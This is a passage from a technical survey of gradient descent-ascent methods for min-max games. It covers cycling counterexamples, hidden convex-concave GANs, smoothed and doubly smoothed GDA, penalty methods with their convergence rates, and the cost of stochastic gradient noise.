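The level lines also have to be compatible with the PL condition. It is enough that f curves upwards in x wherever ∂f/∂x = 0, which is where the level lines are horizontal, and downwards in y wherever ∂f/∂y = 0, which is where they are vertical. In Mourrat's picture, the level lines are horizontal only where y = −γx and vertical only where x = γy, with γ about 0.2531. A level line that meets these two straight lines away from the origin does so exactly once, and all the others run into the origin, where f is zero. The values of f on the two straight lines therefore determine f everywhere. Mourrat takes these values from the quadratic γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2, so the curvature has the right signs.

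Near the origin, f is exactly this quadratic, and the flow spirals inwards, with its distance to the origin shrinking about fivefold each turn. Mourrat proves that this local convergence holds for every two-sided PL game with one variable per player, leaving aside degenerate cases where f is constant along an axis through the critical point. Two-sided PL therefore guarantees convergence at equal speeds from nearby starts but not from distant ones.

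### Strong convexity in one variable does not help

Mourrat then replaces f with F = e^(βf)/β. This function has the same level lines, and its gradient is e^(βf) times that of f, so the GDA flow follows the same closed paths at a different pace. The curvature in x becomes

∂²F/∂x² = (∂²f/∂x² + β(∂f/∂x)²) e^(βf).

The first term is positive where ∂f/∂x is near zero, and a large β makes the second term dominate elsewhere. F is therefore strongly convex in x, and it still satisfies the PL condition in y and has periodic paths.

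Using −e^(−βf)/β instead makes the function strongly concave in y and preserves the PL condition in x. So even when a game is strongly concave in y and has a single critical point, players moving at equal speeds can circle forever. The two-timescale theorem relies on its step sizes as well as strong concavity to rule out this cycling.

An area argument shows that the example cannot be both strongly convex in x and concave in y. The equal-speed flow changes small areas at the rate ∂²f/∂y² − ∂²f/∂x². Because the flow maps the region inside a closed path onto itself, this rate must average zero there. Strong convexity in x and concavity in y would make the rate negative everywhere. With one variable per player, concavity in y therefore rules out such cycles when f is strongly convex in x, but the PL condition in y does not.

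### From the flow to actual steps

Mourrat's theorem covers only the continuous flow, and the cycles in it are neutrally stable. Like the circles of f = xy, they fill a whole region, so a small push moves the players to a neighbouring cycle and they don't return to the original one. Mourrat expects discrete GDA to fail too but leaves the proof to future work.

The tangent argument for f = xy also applies here to simultaneous GDA with equal steps. Each step is tangent to a curve of constant E, and these curves are convex, so a step can't end inside the curve on which it starts. With a constant step size, a run that starts on one of the outer curves drifts outwards until it leaves the square.

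Alternating steps are harder to analyse, because finite steps could turn a neutral cycle into a slow inward spiral. Ha builds a game whose cycle attracts nearby runs of both the simultaneous and the alternating rule. The construction starts from √2 u·a, where the minimiser controls the two-dimensional vector u and the maximiser controls a. The flow on this game circles, but Φ is infinite. Subtracting ‖a‖² gives Φ(u) = ‖u‖²/2, but it also damps the motion. Ha therefore gives the maximiser two more variables, b, and subtracts ½‖R(a, b)‖² for a suitable function R. For every a, some b makes R zero, so the extra term vanishes when the maximiser responds perfectly, and Φ stays the same. A maximiser that follows the gradient lags behind this perfect response, and on the cycle the slope of the extra term cancels the damping and keeps the vector a rotating.

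If gradient descent-ascent starts near this cycle and takes small equal steps, the gradient of Φ always has length at least ½. Rescaling the variables then gives the failures at unequal speeds described earlier. Ha's function is linear in u, so it satisfies the PL condition only for the maximiser. The example therefore doesn't show whether small alternating steps can cycle under two-sided PL.

### Games in which every reasonable method fails

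All of these games have a point where both players would be content to stay. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, gives a game without one. The first player minimises x⁶/6 − x²/2 + s(x, y) and the second minimises y⁶/6 − y²/2 − s(x, y), where

s(x, y) = xy + ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)).

The interaction s is zero-sum, but each player also has a private loss. Both losses go to infinity far from the origin, which would guarantee a minimum for a single continuous loss. But the only critical point in this game is the origin, a strict maximum where each player could lower its own loss by moving in either direction.

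Letcher calls a method reasonable if it stops only at critical points and, with suitable settings, almost never converges to a strict maximum. On this game, any such method must either send both losses to infinity or stay bounded without converging. Letcher tested several methods, including extragradient, optimistic and alternating updates, and all of them cycled in each of 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.01.

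Adding a good solution to the game doesn't prevent failure. Letcher changes the game inside a small disc around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum. The dynamics outside the disc stay the same, so for any fixed, bounded and continuous distribution of starting points, a small enough disc makes the probability of failure as close to one as desired.

Letcher also gives a fully zero-sum game on which the listed methods almost surely cycle when their steps are small. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow*, study a family that contains this game, up to a change of scale, at α = 1:

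f(x, y) = αxy − x²/2 + x⁴/12 + y²/2 − y⁴/12, with α ≥ 1.

Under the equal-speed flow, the squared distance r² from the origin changes at the rate 2r² − (2/3)(x⁴ + y⁴). This is positive when r² is below 3 and negative when r² is above 6, so every path except the one that stays at the origin ends up between the circles r² = 3 and r² = 6. Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien prove that all these paths approach the same cycle.

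Making the maximiser faster does not stop the cycling in this game. At α = 1, Φ has its minimum at x = 0, where y = √3 and y = −√3 are equally good responses. If y is near √3, the minimiser lowers x, and once x is negative the best response is negative too. But gradient ascent stays at the positive local maximum until that maximum disappears at x = −2/3. Then y falls to about −2, x rises to 2/3, and the same happens in reverse. As the speed ratio grows, the swing in x approaches the range from −2/3 to 2/3, whereas on f = xy with y between −1 and 1 it shrank towards zero. If f is concave in y or satisfies the PL condition in y, the maximiser can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

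Randomising the players' choices may not help either. In the version that Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien analyse, each player controls a probability distribution over positions, and every position moves along the averaged gradient with added noise of strength ε. The noise amounts to rewarding each player for the entropy, or spread, of its distribution. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium, and Wang and Chizat asked in 2024 whether the equal-speed flow always converges to it. It does not, because if α is large enough, ε is small enough and the players start on the cycle, their average positions circle the origin forever.

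### Convexity hidden behind a network

Some nonconvex games converge at equal speeds because they are hidden convex-concave games. In such a game, the players control parameters θ and φ, but the payoff depends only on the outputs F(θ) and G(φ), and it is convex in F(θ) and concave in G(φ). Standard GAN objectives have this form if we treat the two networks' outputs as the players' choices.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021), study a small GAN in which the minimiser has to match the variance of a bell curve. If the true variance is 1, the game is

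f(a, v) = (1 − a²)v − v²/2.

The output of the minimiser is u = a², and in terms of u the game is linear in u and strongly concave in v. The solution is u = 1 and v = 0. The equal-speed flow is da/dt = 2av and dv/dt = 1 − a² − v, which gives du/dt = 4uv. The distance to the solution can grow for a while, because the factor 4u makes the output move faster when it is large. Dividing by this factor gives a better measure of progress:

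H = (u − 1 − log u)/4 + v²/2.

Along the flow, dH/dt = (u − 1)v + v(1 − u − v) = −v². So H never increases, and it permanently stops falling only at the solution. Since H is infinite at u = 0, a converges to 1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below zero. If a starts at 0, it stays there, because the output doesn't respond to small changes in a at that point. Flokas and colleagues call a start safe if no such flat point separates a player from its part of the solution.

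They prove that the outputs converge to a solution from every safe start if the hidden game is convex-concave and, for each pair of outputs, strictly convex or strictly concave in at least one player's output. Without the term −v²/2, the hidden game is bilinear, H stays constant and the players cycle. Adding a small quadratic penalty on the outputs makes such games converge but shifts the solution slightly.

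The PL condition is not the reason for this convergence. The GAN example has a stationary point at a = 0 and v = 1 that is not a saddle point, so it can't satisfy two-sided PL. Conversely, Mourrat's function satisfies two-sided PL, but its flow doesn't converge, so it can't be a hidden strictly convex-concave game. The theorem also requires each output to have its own parameters, which is a strong assumption because ordinary networks share parameters across many outputs.

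Penalties on the parameters can also stop cycles. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, trained a very simple GAN on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Without a penalty, simultaneous GDA diverged, alternating GDA cycled and extragradient converged. They then added the penalty (c/2)‖x‖² − (c/2)‖y‖² to the objective. As c increased, simultaneous GDA settled into a cycle, which shrank to a point between c = 0.4 and c = 0.6.

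### A theorem for two-layer networks

In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (December 2025), Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that two ordinary networks with shared parameters can also reach a saddle point. Each player trains a network with one hidden layer. The payoff is a strongly convex loss on the minimiser's outputs, minus a strongly convex loss on the maximiser's outputs, plus a bilinear interaction between the two players' outputs. This makes the game convex-concave in the outputs. By the chain-rule argument above, it satisfies two-sided PL wherever the smallest singular values of both networks' derivative matrices are positive.

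These singular values may shrink during training, so the proof has to keep the parameters close to where they started.

- With random Gaussian initial weights and a wide enough hidden layer, the smallest singular value σ is well above zero at the start with high probability.
- If the derivative matrix changes by at most β times the distance moved, σ stays at least half its initial value within a ball of radius σ/(2β).
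- Inside the ball, the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies, so the lengths of successive steps are bounded by a geometric series. The total path length is at most a constant times the square root of the initial error.
- Sufficient width and small enough initial weights make this length less than the radius, so the run never leaves the ball.

The hidden layers need a width of order n³/d, up to logarithms and a factor for the strength of convexity, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, n³/d is about 40 billion hidden units. For ordinary minimisation, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give a width of order n. The initial weights must also be small, with the product of the two layers' standard deviations at most of order 1/√(d × width). The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and the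 training inputs must be varied enough to cover the input space well.

The players update alternately, with the unequal step sizes of Yang and colleagues. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis stress the alternation, but the difference in speed distinguishes their theorem from Mourrat's counterexample, where both players satisfy the PL condition and move equally fast. The theorem also requires the strongly convex losses, so it doesn't apply to a payoff that contains only the bilinear interaction, however wide the networks are.

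## Smoothing: holding the minimiser near a slowly moving centre

Two-timescale GDA prevents divergence by slowing the minimiser down, and when f is only concave in y, the theorem's step size for x is of order ε⁴. *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) introduces smoothed GDA, which lets both players move at ordinary speed. It adds a third variable z, a centre that slowly follows x, and pulls x towards it.

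### The algorithm

The pull comes from a quadratic term in the objective:

K(x, z; y) = f(x, y) + (p/2)‖x − z‖².

Each iteration takes one descent step on K in x and one ascent step in y, then moves the centre a fraction β of the way to the new x:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η_x(∇_x f(xₜ, yₜ) + p(xₜ − zₜ))

yₜ₊₁ = P_Y(yₜ + η_y ∇_y f(xₜ₊₁, yₜ))

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + β(xₜ₊₁ − zₜ)

The centre is therefore a weighted average of past values of x, with more weight on recent ones. If β = 1, the centre always equals the current x, the pull vanishes, and the method is ordinary alternating GDA.

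The parameter p sets the strength of the pull. Any p above L makes K strongly convex in x, even if f is not. For a fixed centre, the game is then convex in x and concave in y, so it has a saddle point. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues require p > 3L. With L = 1 and p = 4, their general theorem allows η_x up to 0.2, η_y up to about 0.035 and β up to about 0.0002, with a further limit on β that depends on ε. The minimiser can take larger steps than the maximiser, the reverse of two-timescale GDA, because the centre is now the slow variable.

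The pull toward the centre z does not bias the solution. When the algorithm reaches a fixed point, x equals z, so the added term and its gradient are both zero.

### From circles to convergence on f = xy

With equal speeds for the two players, and β now measured per unit of time, the flow on f = xy is

dx/dt = −y − p(x − z), dy/dt = x, dz/dt = β(x − z).

Its characteristic polynomial is

λ³ + (p + β)λ² + λ + β.

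By the Routh-Hurwitz criterion, all three roots of λ³ + aλ² + bλ + c have negative real parts exactly when a and c are positive and ab > c. Here ab > c becomes p + β > β, so the flow converges for every positive p and β.

An energy argument shows why. Let E = x² + y² + (p/β)z². The contributions from xy cancel, as they did for plain GDA, and what remains is

dE/dt = −2px(x − z) + 2pz(x − z) = −2p(x − z)².

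The pull acts like friction on the difference between x and its recent average, z. While the players circle, x keeps moving away from z, so the energy keeps falling. It stops falling for good only if x stays equal to z. Then z is constant, so x is too, which requires y = 0 and then x = 0.

The centre can move too quickly or too slowly. With p = 1, the flow takes the following times to get ten times closer to the origin in the long run.

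| β | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 228 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 10 | 561 |

If the centre is slow, x quickly settles near 0 and y near pz, but y then converges only as fast as the centre does. If the centre is fast, it stays so close to x that it adds hardly any damping.

The friction also outweighs the outward drift caused by finite steps. With p = 1 and a centre that moves 1% of the way to x per step, each simultaneous step of size 0.1 shrinks the distance by about 1.1% in the long run.

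In the game −x²/2 + xy − y²/4, plain GDA converges only if the maximiser is more than twice as fast as the minimiser. Smoothing also removes this requirement. At equal speeds, with p = 2 and β = 0.1, the smoothed flow has characteristic polynomial λ³ + 1.6λ² + 1.45λ + 0.05. The coefficients are all positive and 1.6 × 1.45 > 0.05, so the flow converges by the Routh–Hurwitz criterion.

### The centre descends the Moreau envelope

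For a fixed centre z, let x*(z) be the minimiser's position at the saddle point of K. If the maximiser responds perfectly, K becomes Φ(x) + (p/2)‖x − z‖², and x*(z) minimises this sum. The minimum value, P(z), is the Moreau envelope of Φ with λ = 1/p, and its gradient is p(z − x*(z)). The centre's update is therefore

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − (β/p)∇P(zₜ) + β(xₜ₊₁ − x*(zₜ)),

as Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, write it for a later method of the same type. The centre takes gradient steps of size β/p on the envelope, with an error that depends on how far x is from x*(z).

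In the last example, Φ(x) = x²/2 and the envelope is z²/3. Exact gradient flow on the envelope at speed β/p = 0.05 would shrink z at a rate of 0.033. The slowest root of the cubic is −0.036, which is close to this rate, so the centre's descent on the envelope accounts for nearly all the convergence time.

In two-timescale GDA, the envelope appears only in the proof. The minimiser follows approximate subgradients of Φ, which jump wherever Φ has a kink. In *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) attribute the method's slow convergence rate to these jumps. Smoothed GDA instead descends a function without kinks.

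### Why the method makes progress

The proof has to show that x stays close enough to x*(z) even though the players take only one step each before the centre moves again. Let d(y, z) be the minimum of K over x, which is what the maximiser can secure with y when the minimiser responds perfectly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the potential

φ = K − 2d + 2P = (K − d) + (P − d) + P.

The first bracket is the payoff gap between the minimiser's current point and its best reply, and the second is the maximiser's shortfall in the game with centre z. Both are nonnegative. The last term is the envelope, which is never below the minimum of Φ. The x-step reduces the first bracket, the y-step reduces the second, and the z-step reduces the envelope, but each step can also raise the other terms.

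Write x(y, z) for the minimiser's best reply to y, and y⁺ for the point that one ascent step on d would reach from y. With suitable step sizes, the potential falls in each iteration by at least

‖xₜ − xₜ₊₁‖²/(8η_x) + ‖yₜ − yₜ⁺‖²/(8η_y) + (pβ/8)‖zₜ − xₜ₊₁‖² − 24pβ‖x*(zₜ) − x(yₜ⁺, zₜ)‖².

Only the last term is negative. It arises because the centre follows the minimiser's response to the current y, which may not be the optimal y for that centre.

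An error bound controls this term through the maximiser's own movement. Strong convexity of K in x gives

((p − L)/2)‖x*(z) − x(y, z)‖² ≤ P(z) − d(y, z).

Because d is concave in y, the shortfall on the right is at most the slope of d times the diameter D of Y. The slope is roughly ‖y − y⁺‖/η_y, so the squared error in x is at most a constant times D‖y − y⁺‖.

The general case is slow because only one side is squared. In the earlier game x²/2 + y(0.0001 + 0.01x), with p = 4 and the centre at 0, the slope of d at y = 0 is 0.0001. But the best y is 1, and moving y there would shift the minimiser's reply by 0.002, twenty times the slope.

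Let δ = ‖y − y⁺‖. The maximiser's movement lowers the potential by an amount of order δ², while the negative term is at most of order βDδ. The potential therefore falls as long as δ is above a constant times βD. Once δ is smaller than that, the error in x is at most of order √β D. With β of order ε²/(L²D²), this error is small enough that the run has reached an ε-stationary point, provided the other movements are small too. Until then the potential falls by at least order βε² per step, so the run takes on the order of 1/(βε²) steps, which is of order ε⁻⁴.

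Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 10,000, compared with a million for two-timescale GDA. The theorem also does not need the earlier assumption that the slope of f in x is bounded. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues proved the rate for joint stationarity of f, and later work extended it to stationarity of Φ.

### Faster convergence for the worst of finitely many losses

In robust training, Φ is the maximum of finitely many smooth losses. For such games Zhang, Xiao and colleagues prove a rate of ε⁻² under two further conditions:

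- At every stationary point, each loss with zero weight is strictly below the highest loss. This is called strict complementarity.
- The set of x where Φ(x) ≤ R is bounded for every R, or the centres stay bounded for some other reason.

Near a solution, the error in x is then at most a constant times ‖y − y⁺‖. The negative term becomes a multiple of β‖y − y⁺‖², which the maximiser's progress outweighs once β is below a threshold that does not depend on ε. β can therefore be held constant, so 1/(βε²) is of order ε⁻². The theorem shows that a suitable β exists but doesn't give a way to compute it for a given model.

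The game f = xy with y between −1 and 1 belongs to this class, since Φ(x) = |x| is the maximum of x and −x. Both losses have weight ½ at the only stationary point, (0, 0), so strict complementarity holds. Two-timescale GDA circles forever on this game, but smoothed GDA converges to (0, 0) because every limit point of smoothed GDA is a stationary point.

Strict complementarity can fail when losses tie. If ℓ₁ = x² and ℓ₂ = 2x², putting all the weight on ℓ₁ is a solution at x = 0, even though the two losses are equal there. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue that such ties are exceptional when the data come from a continuous distribution and the objective has a linear term. They also give a weaker rank condition that suffices.

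They trained a classifier of handwritten digits against an opponent that perturbs the images. Smoothed GDA brought the loss below 0.2 in 5 passes through the data, while a nested method with a guarantee of ε^(−3.5) took more than 14.

### A smaller power of the condition number

Concavity is not essential for smoothing to help. In *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (2021), Yang, Orvieto and colleagues assume only the PL condition in y. They prove that smoothed GDA then needs on the order of κε⁻² gradient computations, compared with κ²ε⁻² for plain alternating GDA. Their settings are

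p = 2L, η_x = 1/(3L), η_y = 1/(144L), β = 1/(230,400κ).

Smoothing helps because the method descends the envelope instead of Φ. Φ can have curvature as large as 2κL, but the envelope with p = 2L has curvature of at most 2L for any κ. The maximiser still needs about κ steps to respond to a change, so the centre can move only about 1/κ of the way to x in each step.

The output is a point where the slope in x is at most ε and the slope in y is at most ε/√κ. Converting it into a stationary point of Φ takes about κ log κ more gradient computations, which is negligible for small ε. Pan and Li (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex–PŁ Minimax Optimization* that no deterministic method using only function values and gradients can improve on the order κε⁻² under the PL condition.

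The theoretical β is far smaller than the values that work in practice. Yang, Orvieto and colleagues fitted a network with two hidden layers to 1,000 synthetic data points while an opponent perturbed the target values. With p = 10 and β = 0.5, smoothed GDA converged much faster than alternating GDA with the same step sizes. However, the maximiser's step size was 10,000 times the minimiser's (5 versus 0.0005), so the experiment shows that the pull helps at a very high ratio, but not that it makes a high ratio unnecessary.

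### Penalising the maximiser instead

Researchers also use "smoothing" to mean subtracting a small penalty from the maximiser's payoff, such as (s/2)‖y − y₀‖² for some fixed y₀ in Y. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues call this dual perturbation. The penalty makes the payoff strongly concave in y with μ = s, so κ is about L/s, but it also changes the game.

Let Φ_s be the primal function of the penalised game. The penalty is never negative, so Φ_s(x) ≤ Φ(x). The maximiser can still play its old best response, on which the penalty is at most sD²/2. Hence

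0 ≤ Φ(x) − Φ_s(x) ≤ sD²/2.

The solution can also move. Suppose two groups have losses 2x and −x near the solution. The worst-group loss is lowest at x = 0, where both losses are zero. A penalty centred on equal weights moves the solution to x = −s/9, where the losses are −2s/9 and s/9. With or without the penalty, the weights at the solution are ⅓ and ⅔, because the two slopes cancel only at those weights. The penalised opponent chooses unequal weights only if the losses differ, so the losses can't be equal at the penalised solution.

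How small s must be depends on the target. For joint stationarity, s = ε/D is small enough. The penalty changes the slope in y by at most sD, so an ε-stationary point of the penalised game is then a 2ε-stationary point of the original. With this choice of s, κ is about LD/ε.

Stationarity of Φ requires a much smaller penalty. Let x₁ minimise Φ(x) + L‖x − z‖² and let x₂ minimise Φ_s(x) + L‖x − z‖². Both functions are strongly convex with constant L, and their values differ by at most sD²/2. At x₂, the first function is therefore at most sD²/2 above its minimum, which gives

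(L/2)‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≤ sD²/2, or ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ D√(s/L).

The gradients of the two envelopes are 2L(z − x₁) and 2L(z − x₂), so they differ by at most 2D√(Ls). Setting s = ε²/(4LD²) makes this bound equal to ε, and κ is then about 4L²D²/ε². With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is about 100 for joint stationarity and 40,000 for stationarity of Φ.

Substituting these values of κ into the strongly concave rates gives the rates for penalised methods. For example, κ²ε⁻² becomes ε⁻⁴ if κ is of order 1/ε, and ε⁻⁶ if κ is of order 1/ε². Ignoring logarithms and constants, the rates are as follows.

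| Method | Strongly concave in y | Concave: joint stationarity | Concave: stationarity of Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale GDA | κ²ε⁻² | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |
| GDA with penalty | same | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Smoothed GDA | κε⁻² | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ |
| Smoothed GDA with penalty | same | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ |
| Best nested methods | √κ ε⁻² | ε^(−2.5) | ε⁻³ |
| Moving-centre extragradient | √κ ε⁻² | ε^(−2.5) | ε⁻³ |

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues prove the rates for penalised and smoothed GDA in the concave case, and construct games on which the methods need that many steps when run with the step sizes in their theorems. A penalty alone therefore doesn't improve the rate for Φ. Earlier comparisons did not show this because they compared results for one kind of stationarity with results for the other.

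Shrinking the penalty during the run removes the bias in the limit. If sₜ falls to zero but t·sₜ goes to infinity, for example with sₜ = 1/√t, then smoothed GDA with a penalty has a subsequence whose limit points are all exactly stationary. GDA with a penalty but no centre needs a slower decay, with t·sₜ² going to infinity. No such result is known for smoothed GDA without a penalty in general nonconvex-concave games, because the existing proof doesn't exclude the possibility that the potential rises infinitely often.

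For group weights, a common alternative is an entropy penalty, τ times the sum of yᵢ log(myᵢ), which also appears in learning rules for games with several stages. It lies between 0 and τ log m, so it lowers the value by at most τ log m, about 6.9τ for 1,000 groups. Its second derivative in each weight is τ/yᵢ, which is at least τ, so the game becomes strongly concave with μ = τ. The primal function becomes a soft maximum, τ log of the average of exp(ℓᵢ/τ). But the penalty's slope is infinite where a weight is zero, so the theorems for smooth f do not directly apply.

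### Catching up with nested methods

Using both a centre and a penalty makes the game for each fixed centre strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. A nested method solves this game almost exactly before it moves the centre. The best inner solvers need about √κ steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and the centre has to move on the order of ε⁻² times, which gives the fifth row of the table. The user has to decide how accurately to solve each inner game, and some of these methods have three nested loops.

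Zhang, Xu and So reach the same exponents with a single loop and without the logarithm. They replace the GDA step with an extragradient step and add momentum to the maximiser's updates. They need the momentum because the penalised game has curvature of at least L in x but possibly only s in y. Momentum reduces the dependence on the condition number from κ to √κ, as it does in ordinary convex minimisation. Each iteration uses at most three gradient computations.

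Their lower bounds show that a broad class of methods using only gradients cannot improve either exponent. Wu and Gu (2026) obtain the same ε⁻³ lower bound for Φ in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, as does *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026).

The constants are large, however. If L, D and the initial gap Δ are all 1 and ε is 0.01, the theorem's settings call for about 70 billion steps to reach joint stationarity, although ε^(−2.5) is only 100,000. The exponents describe how the number of steps grows as ε shrinks, but they don't show which method is fastest at the accuracy a user wants.

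### Smoothing both players

A fixed reference point y₀ biases the solution, but one that follows y does not. Doubly smoothed GDA, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each player a moving centre:

F(x, y, z, v) = f(x, y) + (r₁/2)‖x − z‖² − (r₂/2)‖y − v‖².

The players take alternating gradient steps on F, and then z moves a small fraction of the way to x and v a small fraction of the way to y. At a fixed point of these updates, z = x and v = y, so both added terms are zero.

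The purpose is to avoid having to know which player has the easier problem. Smoothed GDA must put its centre on the nonconvex side, and it converges slowly if the user picks the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues prove that doubly smoothed GDA reaches an ε-stationary point in order ε⁻⁴ steps, with one set of parameters, if f is concave in y or convex in x. The same holds if either player's objective satisfies the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KŁ) condition, which for the maximiser reads

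(max_{y′} f(x, y′) − f(x, y))^θ ≤ ‖∇_y f(x, y)‖/τ

away from the boundary of Y, for some τ > 0 and θ between 0 and 1. The PL condition is the case θ = ½. If the user knows θ, adjusted parameters improve the rate to ε⁻² for θ up to ½ and to ε^(−4θ) above that.

This generality makes the method slower on easy problems. *Doubly Smoothed Optimistic Gradients* (Zheng, So and Li, 2025) proves that on convex-concave games it needs on the order of ε⁻² steps to bring the duality gap down to ε, where extragradient needs ε⁻¹. It is slower because it essentially runs plain GDA on a regularised game. Adding the correction from optimistic GDA reduces the number of steps to order ε⁻¹ when the user knows that the game is convex-concave, and keeps it at order ε⁻⁴ on nonconvex-concave games. With a single set of parameters for all these games, the convex-concave rate is still ε⁻².

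Zheng and colleagues also tested doubly smoothed GDA on four small games that satisfy none of these conditions and on which other methods cycle or diverge, and it converged on all four. They have no theorem for such games. The hardness result of Kalavasis and colleagues makes a fast method for all such games unlikely, even with one variable per player.

Breaking a cycle also doesn't guarantee a good solution. Near the origin, Letcher's zero-sum game is approximately xy − x²/2 + y²/2, and plain GDA moves away from that point. But if both pulls have strength 1.5 and both centres move at rate 0.1, all eigenvalues of the linearised flow of doubly smoothed GDA have negative real parts, and the slowest pair is about −0.03 ± 0.13i. Players who start near the origin therefore converge to it, even though each player's position there is, at least locally, the worst possible against the other's current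 choice.

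## What gradient noise costs, and what no method can beat

The rates in the earlier sections are for players who know their exact slopes. In robust training an exact slope takes a full pass through the data, so in practice the players estimate it from a few randomly chosen examples. Such an estimate G(x, y) is a stochastic gradient. The standard assumptions are that it equals ∇f(x, y) on average and that its variance is at most σ²:

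E‖G(x, y) − ∇f(x, y)‖² ≤ σ².

For example, if half the examples have slope 3 and half have slope −1, the true slope is 1 and the slope of a single random example differs from it by 2, so the variance σ² is 4. The mean slope of m independent examples has variance σ²/m. When gradients are noisy, we count the number of gradients sampled, so a step with a batch of m examples counts as m.

### Noise on a game without curvature

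Take f = xy again, with noise of total variance σ² in the two slopes. The noise averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the cross terms. Under simultaneous GDA with step size η, the squared distance r² from the origin obeys

E[rₜ₊₁²] = (1 + η²)E[rₜ²] + η²σ².

If we add σ² to both sides, the right-hand side becomes (1 + η²)(E[rₜ²] + σ²), so noise has the same effect as an extra σ² of squared distance at the start. Even a run that begins at the equilibrium moves away from it, and with η = 0.1 and σ = 1 it is typically at distance 1.3 from the equilibrium after 100 steps.

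Under alternating GDA, the noise accumulates as a random walk. If the two players' errors are independent, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy, which exact alternating steps conserve, grows by η²σ² per step on average. A run that starts at the origin with the same settings is typically 3.2 away from it after 1,000 steps and 10 away after 10,000. Decreasing the step sizes so that the sum of their squares is finite limits the total effect of the noise, but the method still has no tendency to return the players to the origin.

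### The floor under the tracking error

Strong concavity provides a pull. Let f(x, y) = xy − μy²/2 and hold x fixed for now. The best response is x/μ, and a noisy ascent step changes the tracking error e = y − x/μ to

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − η_yμ)eₜ + η_yζₜ,

where ζₜ is the noise. The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a new one. The two balance when

E[e²] = η_yσ²/(μ(2 − η_yμ)),

which is about η_yσ²/(2μ) for small steps. More steps don't lower this floor, because it depends only on the step size.

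The minimiser's slope is y, while the slope of Φ is x/μ, so the minimiser's slope is wrong by exactly the maximiser's error e, even if the minimiser's own samples have no noise. With μ = 0.1, η_y = 0.1 and σ = 1, the typical error is 0.71. The maximiser can reduce it to 0.01 by using batches of about 5,000 examples or a step size 5,000 times smaller.

Both remedies use about 350,000 examples to halve an old error. This takes 69 steps with the large batch and about 350,000 steps of one example each with the small step. Batches have the practical advantage that a computer can process their examples in parallel.

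A decreasing step size removes the floor. In this example, η_y = 1/(μ(t + 1)) at step t makes the error after T steps equal to the average noise divided by μ, so E[e²] = σ²/(μ²T). But this works only because x is fixed. If x keeps moving, a maximiser whose steps have become tiny can't follow it, so the minimiser's steps have to shrink as well.

The floor also appears when both players move. On μx²/2 + xy − μy²/2 with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the step size that converges fastest with exact gradients, 0.099, leaves the players at a typical distance of 1 from the equilibrium. A step size of 0.01 lowers this distance to 0.23, but players starting far away then need about 2,420 steps instead of 463 to get ten times closer.

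### What noise does to the two-timescale rates

The general theorem with exact gradients uses η_y = 1/L. At that step size the floor for the squared tracking error is of order σ²/(Lμ), which causes a squared error of order κσ² in the minimiser's slope. A batch of m examples divides this by m, so m has to be of order κσ²/ε². Lin and colleagues prove that stochastic two-timescale GDA works with

m = max{1, 48κσ²/ε²}

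and the same step sizes as before. It still takes on the order of κ²ε⁻² steps, so the total is of order κ³σ²ε⁻⁴. With κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each step needs 48,000 examples. In their own experiments on robust logistic regression, they tried batches of 10, 100 and 200.

With one example per step, their method of proof gives only κ³ε⁻⁵. Ha proves a bound that needs no batches and covers strongly concave games without constraints on y, because it assumes only the PL condition. With a step-size ratio of 16κ², the average of ‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² over T steps is at most a constant times

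Δ/(η_xT) + κ⁴Lη_xσ².

The first term is the error that more steps can still remove, and the second is the error that remains however many steps are taken. The factor κ⁴ comes from the maximiser, whose noise adds an amount proportional to η_y² = 256κ⁴η_x² at each step. Halving ε requires dividing η_x by four, and making the first term small enough then takes 16 times as many steps. The total is therefore of order κ⁴σ²ε⁻⁴, which is smaller than κ³ε⁻⁵ once ε is below about 1/κ.

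If f is only concave in y, Lin and colleagues' theorem gives a bound of order ε⁻⁸ on the number of gradient evaluations, using one example per step. Noise adds about η_yσ² to the maximiser's average gap in value, and this gap must be of order ε²/L, so η_y must be of order ε². The maximiser then moves more slowly than with exact gradients, so the minimiser's step size must fall from order ε⁴ to order ε⁶. The run takes about 1/(η_xε²) steps, so the total is of order ε⁻⁸. A batch of order σ²/ε² would allow the larger step sizes of the exact case, but the total would be the same. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 100 million.

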